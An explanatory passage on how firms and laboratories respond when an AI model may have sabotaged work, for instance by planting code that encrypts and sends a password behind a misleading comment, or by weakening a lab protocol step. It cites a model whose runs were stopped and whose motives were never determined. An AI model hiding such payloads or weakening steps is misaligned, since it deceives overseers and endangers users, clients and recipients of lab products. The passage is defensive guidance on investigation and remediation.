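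Error and intent are much harder to separate, since either may recur when the tester repeats the request. Signs of disguise are better evidence of intent than harm is. A wrong port number is probably a mistake, but a misleading comment beside code that encrypts and sends a password is hard to explain as one. Even then, the model may have been trying too hard to complete the task, as Mythos 5 apparently was in July. AISI published its investigation of that case on 23 October, almost three months after stopping the runs, and could not determine the model's motives even with the transcripts.

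A firm that can't see the model's reasoning is unlikely to find out whether the model inserted a payload deliberately. The firm can record the cause as unknown and stop using the model for sensitive work until the provider has investigated. It doesn't need to establish intent before replacing credentials or warning clients.

A laboratory that finds a weakened step should keep the leftover samples, the batch numbers of its reagents and any robot log, then list every result that relied on the protocol. Some of those results may be recoverable. In the Bradford example, every reading was exactly twice the true value, so the biologist could halve the old figures after confirming the error on a few stored samples. If the faulty step was sterile filtration, recalculating won't fix the batch, and the laboratory must set aside the remaining vials and contact anyone who received one.
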